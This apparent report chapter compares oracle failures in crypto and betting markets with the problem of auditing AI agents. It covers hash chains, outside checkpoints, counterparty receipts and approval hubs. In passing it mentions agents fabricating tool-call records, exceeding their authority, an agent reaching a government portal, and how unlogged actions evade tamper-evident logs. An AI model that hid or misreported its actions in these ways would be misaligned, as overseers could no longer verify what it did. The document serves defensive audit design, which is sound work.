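DAI is a token meant to trade at one dollar. On 26 November 2020 its price on Coinbase Pro briefly rose to about $1.30, so Compound valued a debt of 1,000 DAI at about $1,300. If the borrower's collateral was worth less than that, anyone could repay the debt and take collateral of equal value plus an 8% bonus.

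Other users seized $88.4 million of collateral in this way, according to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* (2020), and Compound's founder said 124 users were affected. Coinbase accurately reported the price of DAI on its own exchange, but that price was a poor guide to what DAI was worth, since BitPush reported that prices on the exchanges Kraken and Bitfinex had stayed fairly stable.

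Compound's check against Uniswap did not block the $1.30 price for DAI. The contract rejected prices more than 20% away from Uniswap's recent average, so it would have rejected $1.30 if that average had stayed at $1.00. But DAI had also jumped on Uniswap, and the average needed to rise by less than ten cents for $1.30 to pass. It is unclear whether somebody pushed the price up deliberately.

The borrowers bore the loss. Compound's token holders voted by a wide margin to reject a first proposal to compensate them, according to Decentralise's *Compound's Reimbursement Proposal Fails*. Many people thought the system had worked as designed. A second proposal, Compound's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021), passed ten months after the event and paid out about 6.8 million DAI from Compound's reserves. The payment matched the 8% bonus but probably did not cover the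 whole loss, because the liquidations had also valued each DAI of debt at up to $1.30.

By then, Compound's *Oracle Improvement* (2021) had replaced Coinbase's price feed with Chainlink, a service that combines reports from many reporters. It also cut how far a reported price could differ from Uniswap's average to 15%, and let a committee switch a market to Uniswap's price in an emergency.

### Mango Markets and the manipulated fact

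Mango Markets was an exchange that let users borrow against their holdings. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of MNGO, the exchange's own token, and then borrowed about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency against his inflated holdings. As far as the court record shows, the price feed correctly reported the prices at which MNGO was trading, so additional honest reporters would have reported the same prices.

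TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* puts the amount returned to Mango at $67 million, which left the exchange and its users roughly $43 million short. The people who controlled the platform paused it, and deposits plunged.

In April 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge reasoned that the platform had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue".

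Prosecutors appealed in December 2025. They argue that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide set out what borrowers owed. The judge's view of the price is easier to accept than his view of the loan. Eisenberg did not misreport MNGO's trading price, but most people who use a "borrow" function would expect to owe something.

The ruling also doesn't make price manipulation lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court judged the trades on other platforms by their effect on the broader market, not by Mango's rules.

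A much smaller case in 2026 had the same structure. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) describes a settlement between the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, and a former congressman who had bet on an event he controlled. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* explains that the event was his own attendance at the State of the Union address in February 2026. Any oracle could have correctly reported whether he attended. In the settlement, he gave up about $17,500 in profits, paid an equal penalty and accepted a three-year trading ban.

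### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport

Tampering can also happen where a physical event first becomes data. Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, offered bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris and settled them using readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, the recorded temperature there rose sharply and quickly fell again. On 15 April, an anonymous user who had bet on a high of 22°C won $21,398, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

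Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and complained to the airport police of tampering. Its statement, quoted by DL News, cites "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data. Betting on each day was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that police investigated the suspected tampering. A well-timed bet is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the bettor touched the instrument.

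The reading stood out because it was higher than any other in Paris. It would not have changed the outcome of a bet settled on the median of several stations. Signing the data would not have helped, because the reading itself was wrong.

### Deposits, disputes and the vote on Ukraine's minerals

No data feed can settle a question like whether two governments have reached a deal, so Polymarket relies on people for these. It uses UMA, an oracle service that assumes an answer is right unless somebody objects. Polymarket's documentation sets out the steps:

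- A proposer submits an answer with a deposit, typically $750.
- Anyone has two hours to challenge the answer by putting down the same amount. If nobody does, the answer stands.
- A first challenge leads to a new proposal. A second one opens a debate of 24 to 48 hours.
- People who hold UMA's tokens then vote for about 48 hours, with more tokens giving more votes.

Voters earn rewards for accurate answers and lose some tokens for voting wrongly or not voting. But the system's only test of accuracy is the result of the vote, so a voter who expects the majority to be wrong does better by joining it.

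In March 2025 this process settled about $7 million of bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. Nobody had signed a deal, but the vote was "yes", so people who had bet on "no" lost their stakes. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

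Observers dispute whether the vote on Polymarket's $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet was an attack. ForkLog relays a claim that one large holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all votes. *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* includes a reply from a Polymarket user called Tenadome, who said there was no such manipulator. Tenadome said the voters were the same large holders who decide every dispute, and that they ignored Polymarket's clarification of the rules to collect rewards and avoid penalties.

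Two facts support Tenadome's account. A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other holders must also have voted "yes". And *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no large payday for any participant, which would be odd for a planned fraud. But if Tenadome is right, UMA has a worse problem than one dishonest voter, because its ordinary incentives produced a false answer.

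Tenadome also said that these voters do not trade on Polymarket. That is hard to believe of UMA's voters in general, because a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The analysis also found that at least one voter had a financial stake in the result in about one dispute in five, and that the ten largest accounts held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

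Later in 2025, UMA introduced an approved list of proposers for markets that want one, presenting it as a way to improve efficiency (*Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers*, 2025). UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, and that 177 addresses were on the list by November. One month is a short test. The change affects only who may give the first answer, and token holders still make the final decision.

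### Five reports and one witness

The most common defence against a bad reporter is to use several reporters and take the median, the middle value when the reports are sorted by value. Suppose five reporters give a price for DAI, and honest reports fall between $0.99 and $1.01.

| Situation | Reports in order ($) | Median ($) | Average ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports far too high | 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1,000, 1,000 | 1.01 | 400.60 |
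| Two reports far too low | 0, 0, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| One too low, one too high | 0, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01, 1,000 | 1.00 | 200.60 |
| Three reports far too high | 0.99, 1.00, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000 | 600.40 |
| Five reporters copy one exchange | 1.30, 1.30, 1.30, 1.30, 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

If two of five reports are wrong, the median still falls within the range of the honest reports, however extreme the wrong ones are. At most two reports can be higher than the highest honest one, so the median, which is third from the top, cannot be. The same argument works from the bottom. In general, the median of 2f + 1 reports can tolerate f wrong ones. Liars can still push the median to either end of the honest range.

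The median of two reports is their average, so Synthetix would have got the same absurd price from either rule. A median over more markets would probably have protected Compound's borrowers. Coinbase and Uniswap showed the high price while Kraken and Bitfinex did not, so a fifth market near $1.00 would have kept the median near that price.

In the last row, five reporters each signed a report, but they all got the price from the same exchange, so their reports amount to only one independent observation. The contract can count the signatures but can't check where each reporter got the price. Separate exchanges aren't completely independent either, because traders buy a coin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which spreads a distorted price from one market to the next.

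### What it costs to corrupt an oracle

An oracle is safe from a rational attacker only if corrupting it costs more than it pays. Suppose a false report earns the attacker G if it stands. If somebody challenges it successfully, the attacker earns nothing and loses a deposit D. The attack also costs K whatever happens, for instance in bribes. If q is the probability of a successful challenge, the attack loses money on average when

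q × D + K > (1 − q) × G

If an attacker puts up Polymarket's usual $750 deposit to back a false answer worth $100,000, and has no other costs, challenges would have to succeed more than 99.2% of the time to make the attack unprofitable. The deposit alone is a weak deterrent, so most of the protection has to come from people who watch for wrong answers and from the vote that settles disputes.

Delays help because they give these people time to check. A disputed bet can wait four days for an answer, but a lending program can't, because the collateral may have lost half its value by then. A lender therefore has to rely on better sources and on somebody who can stop the feed.

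To corrupt a UMA vote, an attacker needs a majority only of the tokens that people actually vote with. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes on the minerals deal, just over 10 million would have been enough to decide it. A large holder has already bought some of them, and can use the same tokens in the next dispute. Supporters of token voting argue that the vote is too expensive to corrupt. Rock'n'Block's *Inside UMA Oracle*, a blockchain developer's explainer, overstates the cost by saying that an attacker would need a majority of all UMA tokens. It also says that a false result would then reduce the tokens' value.

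The gain from an attack can also grow while its cost stays the same. Météo-France installed its airport thermometer for purposes other than settling bets. Polymarket's users gave people a reason to tamper with it when they started betting on its readings, but nobody had to pay for better protection. Likewise, corrupting a vote costs about the same whether the bets are worth $7 million or hundreds of millions.

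The condition applies only to people who weigh costs and gains. It would not have prevented the accidental fault in the source at Synthetix.

### From a coin's price to a €400 refund

Many people can observe a coin's price at the same time and all state it in dollars, but an AI agent's action usually has only one or two independent witnesses.

Taking a median can then give the wrong answer. Suppose the consumer authority asks how many refunds the shoe shop's agent issued on that Monday and receives five reports: the shop's log, the transcript, a dashboard built from the log, a consultant's summary of the dashboard, and the payment provider's ledger. The first four list three refunds and the ledger lists four. The median is three, which is wrong, and a filter for outliers would discard the ledger, the only report that doesn't come from the shop's own records.

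An authority should treat a disagreement like this as a reason to investigate, and weigh each report by its source. Both tasks require a person or program with information about how each record was produced. A price feed mostly doesn't need this information if enough of its sources are independent.

Agreeing on a description may be harder still. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that the market stalled in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". The bettors had a set of written rules from the start and a strong incentive to read them closely. Nobody writes such rules in advance for an agent's actions. When an OpenAI agent in internal use got into the Australian Medicare portal, the government referred to "files" and the company to one "small test file".

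Even a perfect record of an action may not show who took it. In December 2026, Polymarket users were disputing whether coins belonging to Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, had moved. The ledger records every transfer but not the owner's name. The market's rules rely on one company, Arkham, to identify Nakamoto's wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. An authority has the same difficulty establishing who issued a refund when an AI agent and an employee share an account.

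Companies could remove some of this ambiguity by defining events in terms that a program can check. For example, "a refund above €100 with no matching approval number" is harder to dispute than "the agent exceeded its authority". But such definitions cover only the failures that somebody anticipated, and nobody would have anticipated most of the agents' behaviour in the summer of 2026.

Deposits would work poorly for AI agents without better witnesses. Suppose that hiding an unapproved refund saves the shop €5,000 in fines and trouble, and that the authority catches one hidden refund in a hundred. With no other costs, hiding the refund would be worthwhile unless the shop had at least €495,000 at risk (0.99 × 5,000 / 0.01). If the authority routinely compared the shop's log with the payment provider's ledger and caught nine in ten, about €560 would be enough to deter it. Spending money on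 a second record is therefore a far more effective deterrent than increasing the deposit or fine.

These calculations assume that the gain can be measured in money. A developer that keeps quiet about an escape from a test may be protecting a product launch or its reputation, and no regulator could reliably estimate what that is worth. If the shop never files a report, there is also nothing for anyone to challenge.

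Something like the Mango case could happen at the shop too. If the authority judged the shop by its number of complaints, overly generous refunds would lower that number. Any number of independent witnesses would confirm the lower count, so the authority would need to look at the refunds themselves.

Synthetix's experience applies most directly to AI agents. A system that depends on several witnesses should raise an alarm when one of them stops reporting, and should stop if too few remain. Salfeld-Nebgen's proposed hub, for example, would check signed statements before an agent prescribed a controlled drug. If the drug-interaction service is down, the hub should refuse the prescription instead of proceeding with the statements it has.

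Oracle failures are also easier to study than agent failures because their effects are recorded on a public ledger. After the Compound liquidations, one data service put the total at $103 million, and The Block used the ledger to correct that figure within about a day. Compound's community later used the same ledger to work out how much each borrower should receive. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for the Hugging Face attack. Even the invited investigators had to estimate how much of the record was missing.

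## What does a tamper-evident log prove?

If an outside company ran the shoe shop's recorder, the consumer authority would still want to know that nobody had changed the record afterwards. Most proposals for showing this use cryptographic methods from the early 1990s. These methods are good at exposing later changes to a log, but they don't reveal a refund that the software never recorded.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

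A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is infeasible to find two files with the same hash.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key was used to sign this exact file. The check doesn't show who used the private key, or whether what the file says is true.

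A hash chain links the entries of a log. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Suppose the shop's software had recorded all four of Monday's refunds, and a manager later changed the second from €35 to €25. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

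| Entry | Hash before the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. €20 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. €35, changed to €25 | a94b | 03d7 |
| 3. €50 | 5f20 | c86a |
| 4. €400 | e8d3 | 1b9f |

Nobody touched the third and fourth entries, but their hashes change too, because each hash depends on the one before it. If the manager leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at the second entry. If the manager replaces the last three hashes, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who had kept the old final hash, e8d3, would notice.

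### What a valid chain can hide

The remedy is to store a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash, with an outside party. That party doesn't need to see the log.

| Problem | Chain alone | Chain with outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| The software wrote €5 instead of €50 | Not detected | Not detected |
| The software never recorded the €400 refund | Not detected | Not detected |
| Someone deleted the last entry | Not detected | Detected, if a checkpoint already covered it |
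| Someone with every copy rewrote the whole log | Not detected | Detected, back to the last checkpoint |
| The shop shows different logs to different readers | Not detected | Detected, if the readers use the same checkpoint |

Signing the entries doesn't change the middle column much when the shop holds the signing key, because the shop can also sign the rewritten log.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested most of this on simulated logs of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later entry was linked to it. The chain alone never revealed a second, conflicting version of the log. When they added checkpoints on a public blockchain, they detected every case.

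Dai and colleagues tested the problems that checkpoints can't fix. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false records as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the chain's verification.

The checkpoint has to be beyond the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log in the operator's own systems "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model". One option is an outside timestamping service. *Mandato* (2026) proposes eventually using one with official EU status, so that EU law would presume the checkpoints are intact.

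How often the shop lodges checkpoints also matters. If it lodges one only at midnight, the manager can delete the €400 entry at eleven without leaving a trace.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check a single entry against the end of a chain, a reader needs every later entry too. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root, which can serve as the checkpoint.

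Suppose the customer who received €50 wants to know whether her refund is in the shop's log of four entries. The shop sends her the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two. She hashes her own entry, combines that hash with the fourth entry's, combines the result with the hash of the first two, and compares the final hash with the published root. She needs only two hashes from the shop and doesn't see anyone else's refund.

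Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof. A log of about a million (2^20) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier result in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was about 3 KB.

A similar proof can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Neither proof can show that the log contains every refund the agent issued.

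### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

Browsers already depend on such a system. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site. In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and in July began issuing false certificates in its name.

DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed one for Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, according to the security firm Fox-IT's final report, *Black Tulip* (2012).

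Investigators couldn't establish the extent of the damage from DigiNotar's own records. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found that someone had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries couldn't rule out further misuse. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), says that the false Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records. Investigators identified 531 false certificates, but Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that the final count may never be known.

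Certificate Transparency was the response. Google opened the first log in March 2013, and the system now works like this, as Certificate Transparency's website explains:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits a preliminary version to several public logs, which are Merkle trees that anyone can query.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
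3. The authority attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
4. Outside monitors regularly contact the logs. They tell website owners about new certificates in their names, look for suspicious ones, and check that no log has dropped or changed an old entry.

Anyone can run a monitor, and problems found in logs have had consequences. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* reports that in 2017 the logs showed thousands of improper certificates from Symantec, which all major platforms eventually stopped trusting. In 2016, people discovered that Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority that also ran a log, had accidentally produced two conflicting versions of its log, and Izenpe lost its place as a log operator.

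Two features of this system would be hard to reproduce for AI agents. First, browsers reject certificates that lack the logs' promises, so an attacker gains little by keeping a false certificate out of the logs. A payment provider could likewise refuse any refund without a receipt from an outside log, but most systems that agents act on have no such check. Browsers also took years to adopt the requirement. Chrome's general requirement applied only to certificates issued after April 2018, and MDN's *Certificate Transparency* lists Firefox as adding it much later, in version 135.

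Second, Google knows which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one. The customer who received €400 might see nothing wrong, and a shop can't publish its customers' refunds for others to check, so the consumer authority would have to do the monitoring itself.

### The 2026 proposals for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and anyone can send it a draft. Three individual drafts from early 2026 propose formats for agent records. None is the work of a working group, and their first versions had expired by mid-October.

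*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common format for messages, tool calls and written reasoning, with a signature over the whole record. Investigators could then read logs from different vendors with the same software. The draft's first goal is to assure readers that a recorded conversation actually took place. A signature can't do that alone, because the operator's software could sign an invented conversation. The draft also provides for evidence about how the recording was made, which would help if it came from something the operator couldn't alter.

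*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a SHA-256 chain with optional signatures. Each session should end with a hash that covers all its links, and operators should store that hash in a separate append-only system. To protect privacy, the log holds hashes of inputs, outputs and tool parameters instead of the originals. An investigator therefore could not easily tell a €40 refund from a €400 one without the original request, which would have to come from a second data store that the shop controls.

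*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) comes closest to what an authority would want. In its design, the operator signs a numbered record of every action that moves money, changes a contract or has similar outside effects. An independent custodian holds the chain of records and issues a receipt for each one. If the same organisation fills both roles, the guarantees are void under the draft. Emirdag calls collusion between operator and custodian "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system".

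However, the draft is too optimistic about detecting omissions. It treats a gap in the numbering as evidence that someone suppressed a record, even if an attacker controls the recording software. That works if a record disappears after it has received a number. But if the software never creates a record of the €400 refund, the next action takes the next number, leaving no gap.

Researchers have also built working systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain checkpoints.

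| | Plain log | Full recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per event | 20 microseconds | 48 microseconds |
| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
| Checkpoint cost for 100,000 events | None | $2.30 |

The last figure assumes a checkpoint every 100 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum. The estimate for Ethereum itself is $6,885. These measurements come mostly from simulated workloads, although a test on 38 events from real coding runs showed a similar pattern. Preparing a checkpoint takes around 30 milliseconds, and the agent does not have to wait for the blockchain to accept it.

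Ensuring a log's integrity is therefore practical for almost any operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, however, because their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it.

In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) tested a system that signs, timestamps and logs whole agent runs, and measured how complete its records were. The system's checks rejected all three kinds of tampering tested. It recorded every expected call to models and to tools that used a standard interface. But across ten scenarios it captured only about 65% of the expected evidence, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of events. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check would detect it.

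### Turning a company's statement into a claim that can fail

Companies tend to describe such systems in broad terms, such as "every action is logged". Zhao's chapter on auditable claims, from October 2026, asks what an auditor would need in order to test statements like that. Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things in advance:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period it covers
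- the records that would settle it, who writes them, and that the auditor can get them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The shoe shop might say that a person approves every large refund. An auditable version would say, "Every refund above €100 that the agent issued through our payment provider in March had prior approval under version 3 of our refund policy." The shop would name the provider's ledger and a separate approval server as the records to check. The new claim is narrower, since it leaves out store credit, but an auditor could find it false.

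If the records can neither refute nor confirm a claim, the auditor reports it as "undecidable" and names the missing record. Zhao applies the approach to six common claims, some of which have their own decision rules.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers in the run records that match the documented model, tools and controls | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
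| Every external action is logged | Each action with its details, matched in both directions against an independent record that all such actions must reach | That no action bypassed every recorded route |
| A person approves every external transmission | A separate server's record of a person's approval, covering the exact action and valid at the time | What the person understood; who is legally responsible |
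| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, applied to the action and approval records | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and chain checked against another party's checkpoint, plus a record the agent doesn't write | That the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact version tested, a rerun, and a comparison with a trivial method for each data source | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

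The approval claim is easy to get wrong. In Zhao's teaching case, the agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation before an email goes out, but the authorisation server has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The claim fails if the server's log is complete. The confirmation came from the agent's own interface, so it isn't independent evidence that a person approved that particular email. A shop would also need an approval record that names the customer and the €400.

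The last claim shows how a respectable score can mislead. Zhao reran a benchmark of rules for detecting agents with more permissions than their tasks need. The rules scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, but flagging every agent scored 0.601. On two of the six data sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging every agent.

### Why completeness needs a second record

Zhao proves that the shop's log alone can't confirm its claims, and the proof still holds after the shop adds signatures, a hash chain and outside checkpoints. Leaving a refund out of the log changes none of these, so every check passes whether or not the agent issued a fourth refund.

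The auditor therefore has to compare the log with a record that neither the agent nor its operator writes, such as a payment provider's ledger. The auditor has to check each logged refund against the ledger to see whether it happened, and each refund in the ledger against the log to see whether the log left any out.

Dai and colleagues show that software can do this comparison well. They kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded the harness's traffic with the model and the processes it started. The ledger exposed all 28 false records that the hash chain had verified. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no false additions in 84 unaltered records.

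The ledger needed only about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, so storage isn't a serious obstacle. But the ledger doesn't catch all tampering. For example, it misses a change to the content of a run's final tool result, because the harness never sends that result back to the model. The tests covered only coding tasks that took at most seven minutes. An agent that runs for days and deals with outside companies would need other second records, like the provider's ledger.

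Zhao wants standards to require a named second writer for every class of consequential action. This seems the most useful of the 2026 proposals, although Zhao hasn't yet tested it in an audit. The method depends on the second writer being accurate and outside the operator's control.

### Deleting an entry from a log built to expose deletions

Agent logs often contain personal data, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have it erased in some circumstances. If the shop deletes the record of a customer's refund from its hash chain to comply, the chain breaks just as it would if the shop were hiding something.

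Sharif's solution replaces the deleted entry with a tombstone. The shop destroys the entry's contents but keeps its place in the chain, its old hash, and a note of when and why the deletion happened, so the later links still work. But the shop writes the note, so it could delete the record of an embarrassing refund and claim it was honoring a privacy request. An authority that finds a tombstone should ask to see the request behind it.

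Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event and store it apart from the chain, so the operator can make an event unreadable by destroying its key. But the system derives these keys from a shared key for each batch. Destroying only the key to a customer's event achieves nothing, because anyone with the shared key can regenerate it. Destroying the shared key could make the rest of the batch unreadable too, so the operator must first protect the remaining keys in another way. The researchers don't claim that destroying keys would always satisfy the GDPR.

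Storing only hashes can still reveal private information. If an entry contains only the hash of a refund amount, anyone can find the amount by hashing every plausible value and checking for a match. Emirdag notes that a chain's times and sequence numbers reveal how busy an agent is, even without the contents. His draft leaves erasure to whoever runs the custodian's service.

It is easier to avoid collecting the data. Zhao suggests that the second record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the shop's claim about large refunds, an amount, a time, a transaction number and an approval number might be enough. The customer's name and complaint could stay in a separate file, which the shop could erase without changing the chain. But that file might be the only evidence of why the agent paid €400, so deleting it early to protect the customer's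 privacy could also end the investigation.

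## Can the other party to a transaction, or the hardware, be the witness?

An auditor who wants to check the shoe shop's log needs a second record, most naturally one kept by the other party to the agent's action. Payment providers, websites and government portals already keep such records, but they use different formats, delete them at different times, and hand them over only when asked. Several recent proposals would create the evidence automatically when the agent acts and have a counterparty, a notary or a chip sign it.

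### Receipts from the counterparty

In Sello, the protocol that Figuera proposes, the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. Figuera designed it for owners who pay another company to run their agent and don't fully trust that company. The shoe shop runs its own agent, so it is both owner and operator. For the €400 refund, the protocol would work like this:

1. The shop creates a pair of encryption keys. The public one goes into the token, a signed credential that the agent shows to the services it uses.
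2. The agent asks the payment provider for the refund and shows the token.
3. The provider checks the token, then pays the refund or refuses.
4. The provider writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the shop can read it, signs it with its own key, and files it in a public log built as a Merkle tree.
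5. The shop searches the log for receipts that carry its token's hash. It checks that each one is really in the log, checks the provider's signature against a registry of services' keys, and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor the shop holds the provider's signing key, so they can't forge or alter a receipt. A refused request also produces a receipt.

Receipts take little computing to create and check. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and checking one took about 0.28. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, and an owner could check a day's worth of 100,000 in about 32 seconds. The tests ran on a laptop with a simulated log, so they leave out the time needed to reach a real log. That delay need not hold up the agent, because a provider can answer it first and file the receipt afterwards.

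### Three log entries and four receipts

Suppose Sello had been running on the Monday of the four refunds. The required fields contain only hashes, which would not show the amounts to someone without the original requests. But the format allows optional fields, so assume the provider also includes the amount and a transaction number.

| Time | Provider's receipt | Shop's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
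| 9.14am | €20, success | €20 | Match |
| 10.02am | €35, success | €35 | Match |
| 1.40pm | €50, success | €50 | Match |
| 4.25pm | €400, success | No entry | The log is incomplete |

The receipt also helps establish who asked for the €400. The request came with the agent's token, so an employee using the provider's ordinary website did not make it, although an employee with a copy of the token could have. The receipt doesn't show whether anyone approved the refund, so the authority still needs the list of approvals.

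A mismatch in the other direction would be harder to interpret. If the shop's log had four entries and the search found only three receipts, the agent might have invented a refund, the provider might have failed to file a receipt, or the public log might have returned only some of the matches. Figuera points out that a log could return ten receipts and withhold ten others, and the ten it returned would pass every check. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses for now, may not support searches by token. An owner can get around this by downloading the whole log, or services can file each receipt in several logs.

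A more basic problem for the consumer authority is that the receipts are encrypted to the shop. Figuera suggests also encrypting each one to a regulator, who could then read it without the owner's help, but has not built this. Even without it, the authority could learn something from each receipt's label, which is public and identifies the token involved and the service that signed the receipt. If the authority knew the agent's token, it could count the payment provider's receipts without reading them. If it found four receipts but only three log entries, it would have good reason to ask questions, though the extra receipt might be for a refused request.

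### Where receipts fail

The first difficulty is getting services to take part. Figuera estimates that no services will issue receipts in 2026, because they have no reason to, and suggests this could change through a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, or customers who pay more for services that provide them. Figuera's main candidate for the legal requirement is the EU's logging rules, but they won't cover the shop's refund agent. Payment systems look more promising because the shop's money already passes through them.

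Collusion is a smaller worry in this example. If the payment provider agreed to omit or falsify a receipt, Sello could not detect it from that receipt alone. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest, and a large payment provider would have little to gain from hiding one shop's €400. The risk is greater when the counterparty belongs to the same corporate group as the operator or depends on it for business.

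The most serious gap is that some actions have no counterparty. If the agent grants store credit in the shop's own database, no outside service is involved that could sign a receipt, so the log stays empty, just as it would if the agent had done nothing. Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which certain services issue receipts at regular intervals, so that a missing receipt would be noticeable. Figuera acknowledges that the operator could still block that traffic. Regular receipts from one service would also show only that the connection to it was working, not that the agent was doing nothing elsewhere.

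In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the agent's own software signs a receipt for every tool call. The language model doesn't have the signing key, so if its output describes a tool call that never happened, there will be no matching receipt. This catches invented results with little overhead. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) uses a separate signing service on the same system, and reports that the receipts were enough to fully reconstruct the agent's actions in 85% of test episodes. In both designs, however, the operator controls the machine that signs, so the receipts protect the operator from its agent, but everyone else still has to trust the operator.

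### Vouching for facts before the agent acts

The hub that Salfeld-Nebgen proposes collects its evidence before the action and can therefore prevent it. Take an agent that wants to release a new version of a company's software:

1. The agent declares what it intends to do. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the statements it requires.
2. The agent collects the statements. The testing system confirms that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, the review system that at least two people approved the change, and a security scanner that it found no serious flaws. Each signs its statement together with the identifier and an expiry time.
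3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed rule. It refuses if anything is missing.
4. If the rule allows the release, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a permit for that one action. It logs the decision with all the evidence.

The identifier prevents the agent from reusing last week's approval. The expiry time limits how old a statement can be, though the facts may still change between the check and the action.

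The shop could require two statements for any refund above €100, one from a server that records managers' approvals and one from the warehouse confirming that the shoes came back. This requirement would have blocked the €400 refund, as long as the agent had no other way to reach the payment provider. It would also have left a record of the attempt.

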